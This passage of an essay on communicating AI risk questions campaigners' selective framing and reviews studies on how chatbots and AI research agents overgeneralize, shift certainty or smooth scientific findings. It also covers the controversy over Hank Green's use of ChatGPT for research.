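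The main objection is that communicators tell readers only part of what they believe. Someone who signs a petition to protect children from chatbots may not know that its organizers chose the subject partly to prevent human extinction. She can't question their belief that AI could cause extinction, and if she thinks it is nonsense, she might not want laws designed around it. If she finds out later, she may feel misled and trust the organizers less, even about children, though none of these experiments tested that.

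Campaigners can reply that every writer has to choose a subject, and that harm to children matters even if AI never threatens humanity. This is a good answer when they describe that harm accurately, but it doesn't justify all of their advice. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that a story about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot leads people to overestimate how common such deaths are. They then recommend such stories "regardless of how common they may be", so a writer who follows their advice deliberately leaves out how likely the harm is.

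People who doubt the danger also want less talk of extinction. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. An editor who considers extinction speculative can leave it out without hiding her views from readers.

Engagious found that a script could cover both current AI problems and future catastrophes. It began with the current problems, went on to the Hugging Face incident and the future catastrophes, and ended with policies. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning extinction would not make readers care much less about present harms. Engagious also planned to use the credibility gained from current problems to introduce catastrophic ones. But evidence that AI is taking jobs is not evidence that it could kill everyone, so each claim needs its own support.

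Campaigners could state their motives openly in a leaflet with two sentences: "We want safety tests because of what AI is already doing to jobs and children. Many of us also fear that it could one day cause human extinction, though experts disagree about that." They could test the leaflet with and without the second sentence to see how many signatures they lose by including it.

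## Chatbots as simplifiers: overgeneral summaries and the Hank Green dispute

Anyone who finds a report on nuclear winter too long can ask a chatbot to shorten it, but chatbot summaries often make findings sound broader or more certain than the researchers did. The best-known figures on this come from medicine.

### From "participants" to people in general

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

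1. A generic statement, such as "parental warmth is protective".
2. A result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied.
3. A recommendation, such as advising doctors to use a treatment.

A summary was overgeneral if it contained a broad conclusion and the original did not.

One of their examples concerns climate disinformation, which "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs", according to the original abstract. ChatGPT-4 summarized this as disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change". Switching from the past to the present tense extends the result to the present, and replacing "participants" with "individuals" extends it from the sample to everyone. The sentence also left out the size of the effect, which the abstract had given.

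The new sentence may well be true. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, and they accept that lay readers want to know what a result means for them. Grawitch points out in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose.

The highest rates came from 100 abstracts in medical journals, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion.

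| Model | Broad summaries, simple request | Broad summaries, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Subtracting the 20 original abstracts gives the study's widely quoted range of 26% to 73% for the three worst models. Asking for accuracy made those three worse and roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across all the models. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who think of a pink elephant because someone told them not to, but they did not test that explanation.

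They also compared chatbot summaries of 100 clinical articles with summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for other experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the chatbots. The paper's abstract describes this as nearly five times as likely, but odds are not probabilities. If 40% of the human summaries had broad conclusions, to use an invented figure, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the chatbot summaries did, less than twice as many. The comparison also left out Claude, the most careful model in the other tests, and it provides little evidence about human writers who address the public.

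Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, exaggerated further by saying that chatbots "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The researchers had only compared the summaries with the originals and had not checked whether the conclusions were true.

These rates may not apply to catastrophic risks. Of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, 88 already contained a broad conclusion, so chatbots had little room to broaden them. Many claims about catastrophes also come from models or expert judgment rather than a sample of patients. If a chatbot shortened "could cause severe cooling if enough soot rose" to "could cause severe cooling", it would drop the condition without changing the tense.

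### What newer models do

Newer models have since superseded all ten. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on a related problem, whether a rewritten finding sounds as certain as the original. They asked the models to rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings as if for The New York Times.

| Model | More certain | Less certain | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|
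| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 70% |

GPT-5.4 weakened findings twice as often as it strengthened them, so exaggeration is no longer every model's main error. Journalists changed the certainty of the same findings in 24% of cases, though they were writing real articles with other aims and more context.

Two pieces of advice from 2025 also need revising. In the newer study, instructions to preserve meaning and certainty reduced changes in news rewrites from 64% to 42% on average. Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended setting a model's "temperature" (how random its wording is) to zero, but Belem and colleagues found that this increased distortion. The two studies measured different things, so we can't tell from them whether chatbots now write fewer generic statements.

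The percentages are also rough. An AI model judged which version sounded more certain, and the 129 people who checked a sample of its judgments often disagreed with one another. The model's judgments, however, matched their average opinion better than a typical individual's did.

The models changed the certainty of radiology findings less often than that of scientific findings. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased its own output five times, the share of radiology sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% to 40%. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. A writer who keeps asking for a simpler version should therefore compare the last one with the original rather than with the version before it.

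Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (*Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, 2026) asked people to rate human summaries against those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Raters ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. The raters found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. If easy reading also makes people trust a text more, readers may put more trust in the summaries that raters judged less faithful. Only one of the five collections of texts was popular science, and the results combine all five.

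Some medical studies are more favorable to AI. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* found that AI and human summaries had comparable errors. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reached the conclusion in its title by testing three models on a consensus statement about knee rehabilitation. Both studies could have missed a real difference, because the first was exploratory and the second covered only one statement.

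### How people and chatbots rate generic statements

Chatbots' tendency to use generic statements matters most if lay readers interpret them more broadly than scientists do. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, gave 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 lay people, 240 people with graduate degrees and two chatbots, which they queried 50 times each. Each conclusion appeared as a generic statement ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated from 1 to 5 how widely it applied and how credible it was.

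| Rating of generic statements, compared with lay people | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist who approves a generic statement may therefore have a narrower claim in mind than lay readers do. *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts* (Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' texts are more generic than people's. The chatbots' ratings are consistent with this finding, although they aren't beliefs.

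Peters and colleagues also asked how best to report a treatment result from a single study. Of the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the plain generic version. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic version 52% of the time, often on the grounds that lay readers would find it easiest to interpret.

Putting a finding in the past tense lowered people's and chatbots' ratings of how widely it applied by 0.36 points, but slightly raised its credibility. Hedging slightly lowered credibility. A writer worried about sounding weak can therefore write "the treatment reduced deaths in the trial" without losing readers' trust. It is less clear whether this works for forecasts, since they describe events that haven't happened yet.

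### What Hank Green used ChatGPT for

In the summer of 2026, some viewers suspected SciShow's Hank Green of reading an AI-generated script in a video because he said "I appreciate the pushback," a phrase chatbots often use. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘I’m mortified’* that Green said he had used the phrase spontaneously with a guest, but that he had used ChatGPT to research the script.

Green apologized on Reddit, writing that he had relied "too heavily on AI as a research aid". ChatGPT had quickly found papers he didn't know existed, but he thought his work had suffered because he had not found his own ways into a topic. *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use* (Pearl, 2026) quotes him calling his use of AI "careless" and unhealthy. He said he would pause videos on his personal channel and two daily word puzzles.

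Viewers had looked for AI in the wording, where it is easiest to notice. Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos* drew attention to the earlier research stage, when a chatbot that finds and summarizes papers can shape how a writer understands a subject. A writer who puts every sentence in her own words can still repeat a chatbot's choice of evidence. Green admitted that "my own process isn't actually clear to me", and a writer who is unsure of that can't easily tell which of his conclusions need checking. Neither Rogelberg nor Scientific American mentions a factual error that ChatGPT caused.

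Science communicators differ in what they use AI for. Joe Hanson, who hosts *Be Smart* on PBS, told Scientific American that he had used it to work through complex topics. The molecular biologist Raven Baxter uses it for coding and to learn what interests her audience, but prefers to ask other scientists about subjects outside her expertise. One advantage of asking a scientist is that they might mention a dispute Baxter had not thought to search for.

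Tracing each AI-supplied fact to a source, as in Kurzgesagt's 2025 example, would catch invented facts but would be less likely to reveal an important paper that the AI had missed.

### When AI does the reading

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had seven AI systems write research reports with citations, then compared each report's main conclusions with the documents it cited. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole supports only a weaker or narrower claim.

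All seven systems smoothed some conclusions. The share materially smoothed was roughly a quarter for the two GPT-5.6 systems, about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and around nine in ten for Gemini Deep Research. Questions about which of two approaches was more promising were especially likely to produce smoothing, perhaps because they encourage the system to choose one.

One reason is that the systems often cited pages they had not opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%, relying mostly on search excerpts. The researchers then gave the systems the full documents, instructions to match each claim to the evidence, or both.

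| Conclusions with material smoothing | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

A writer can do the same by uploading the papers and asking for each conclusion's limits. Even so, between an eighth and a quarter of the conclusions remained too strong. The exact shares are uncertain because an AI judge assigned the scores, and a human rater agreed with only 62% of the cases it flagged as material smoothing.

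### AI as a checker

Writers can also use AI to check their own drafts. According to Liu and colleagues, automated checks can detect obvious errors, such as a wrong name or a missing "not". They are less reliable when a quantity has changed, cause and effect are reversed, or a claim combines several facts.

A checker that accepts only what is in the source can also flag accurate statements as errors, because human writers often add background that the original paper's readers would already know. In the popular science texts, human summaries scored below the models' average when Liu and colleagues counted anything absent from the source as an error, but their scores rose when the researchers checked the additions against outside knowledge. A writer who deleted everything such a checker flagged might remove explanations that lay readers need.

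Checking one sentence at a time can't reliably detect smoothing, because each sentence may have a source that supports it. People also make the mistake of smoothing. Kurzgesagt's nuclear winter film, for example, cites research for its claims but doesn't mention the Los Alamos results.

Singha Roy and colleagues dealt with this by having one AI agent look for evidence that supported a claim and another look for evidence that limited or contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 5's reports initially scored 64.4, and gained 1.1 points when it was told to revise them without new material, compared with 12 points when it was given the evidence from both agents. A writer working on a text about nuclear winter could likewise ask a chatbot for the strongest evidence against each main claim, then read the cited papers herself. The agents searched only the documents a report had already cited, so she would still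 have to look elsewhere for dissenting research.

Simply asking an AI for a verdict is less useful. AI judges can prefer one text over another because of the order in which the texts appear, so *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had the judges compare summaries of Guardian science articles in both orders.

There is little evidence on how well people and AI check texts together. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with technical backgrounds found the AI simplifications easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgments. Experts then edited the same simplifications because some had lost scientific meaning. The researchers compared the edited and unedited texts with automatic scores, so the results can't show whether an expert working with AI makes fewer mistakes than one working alone.
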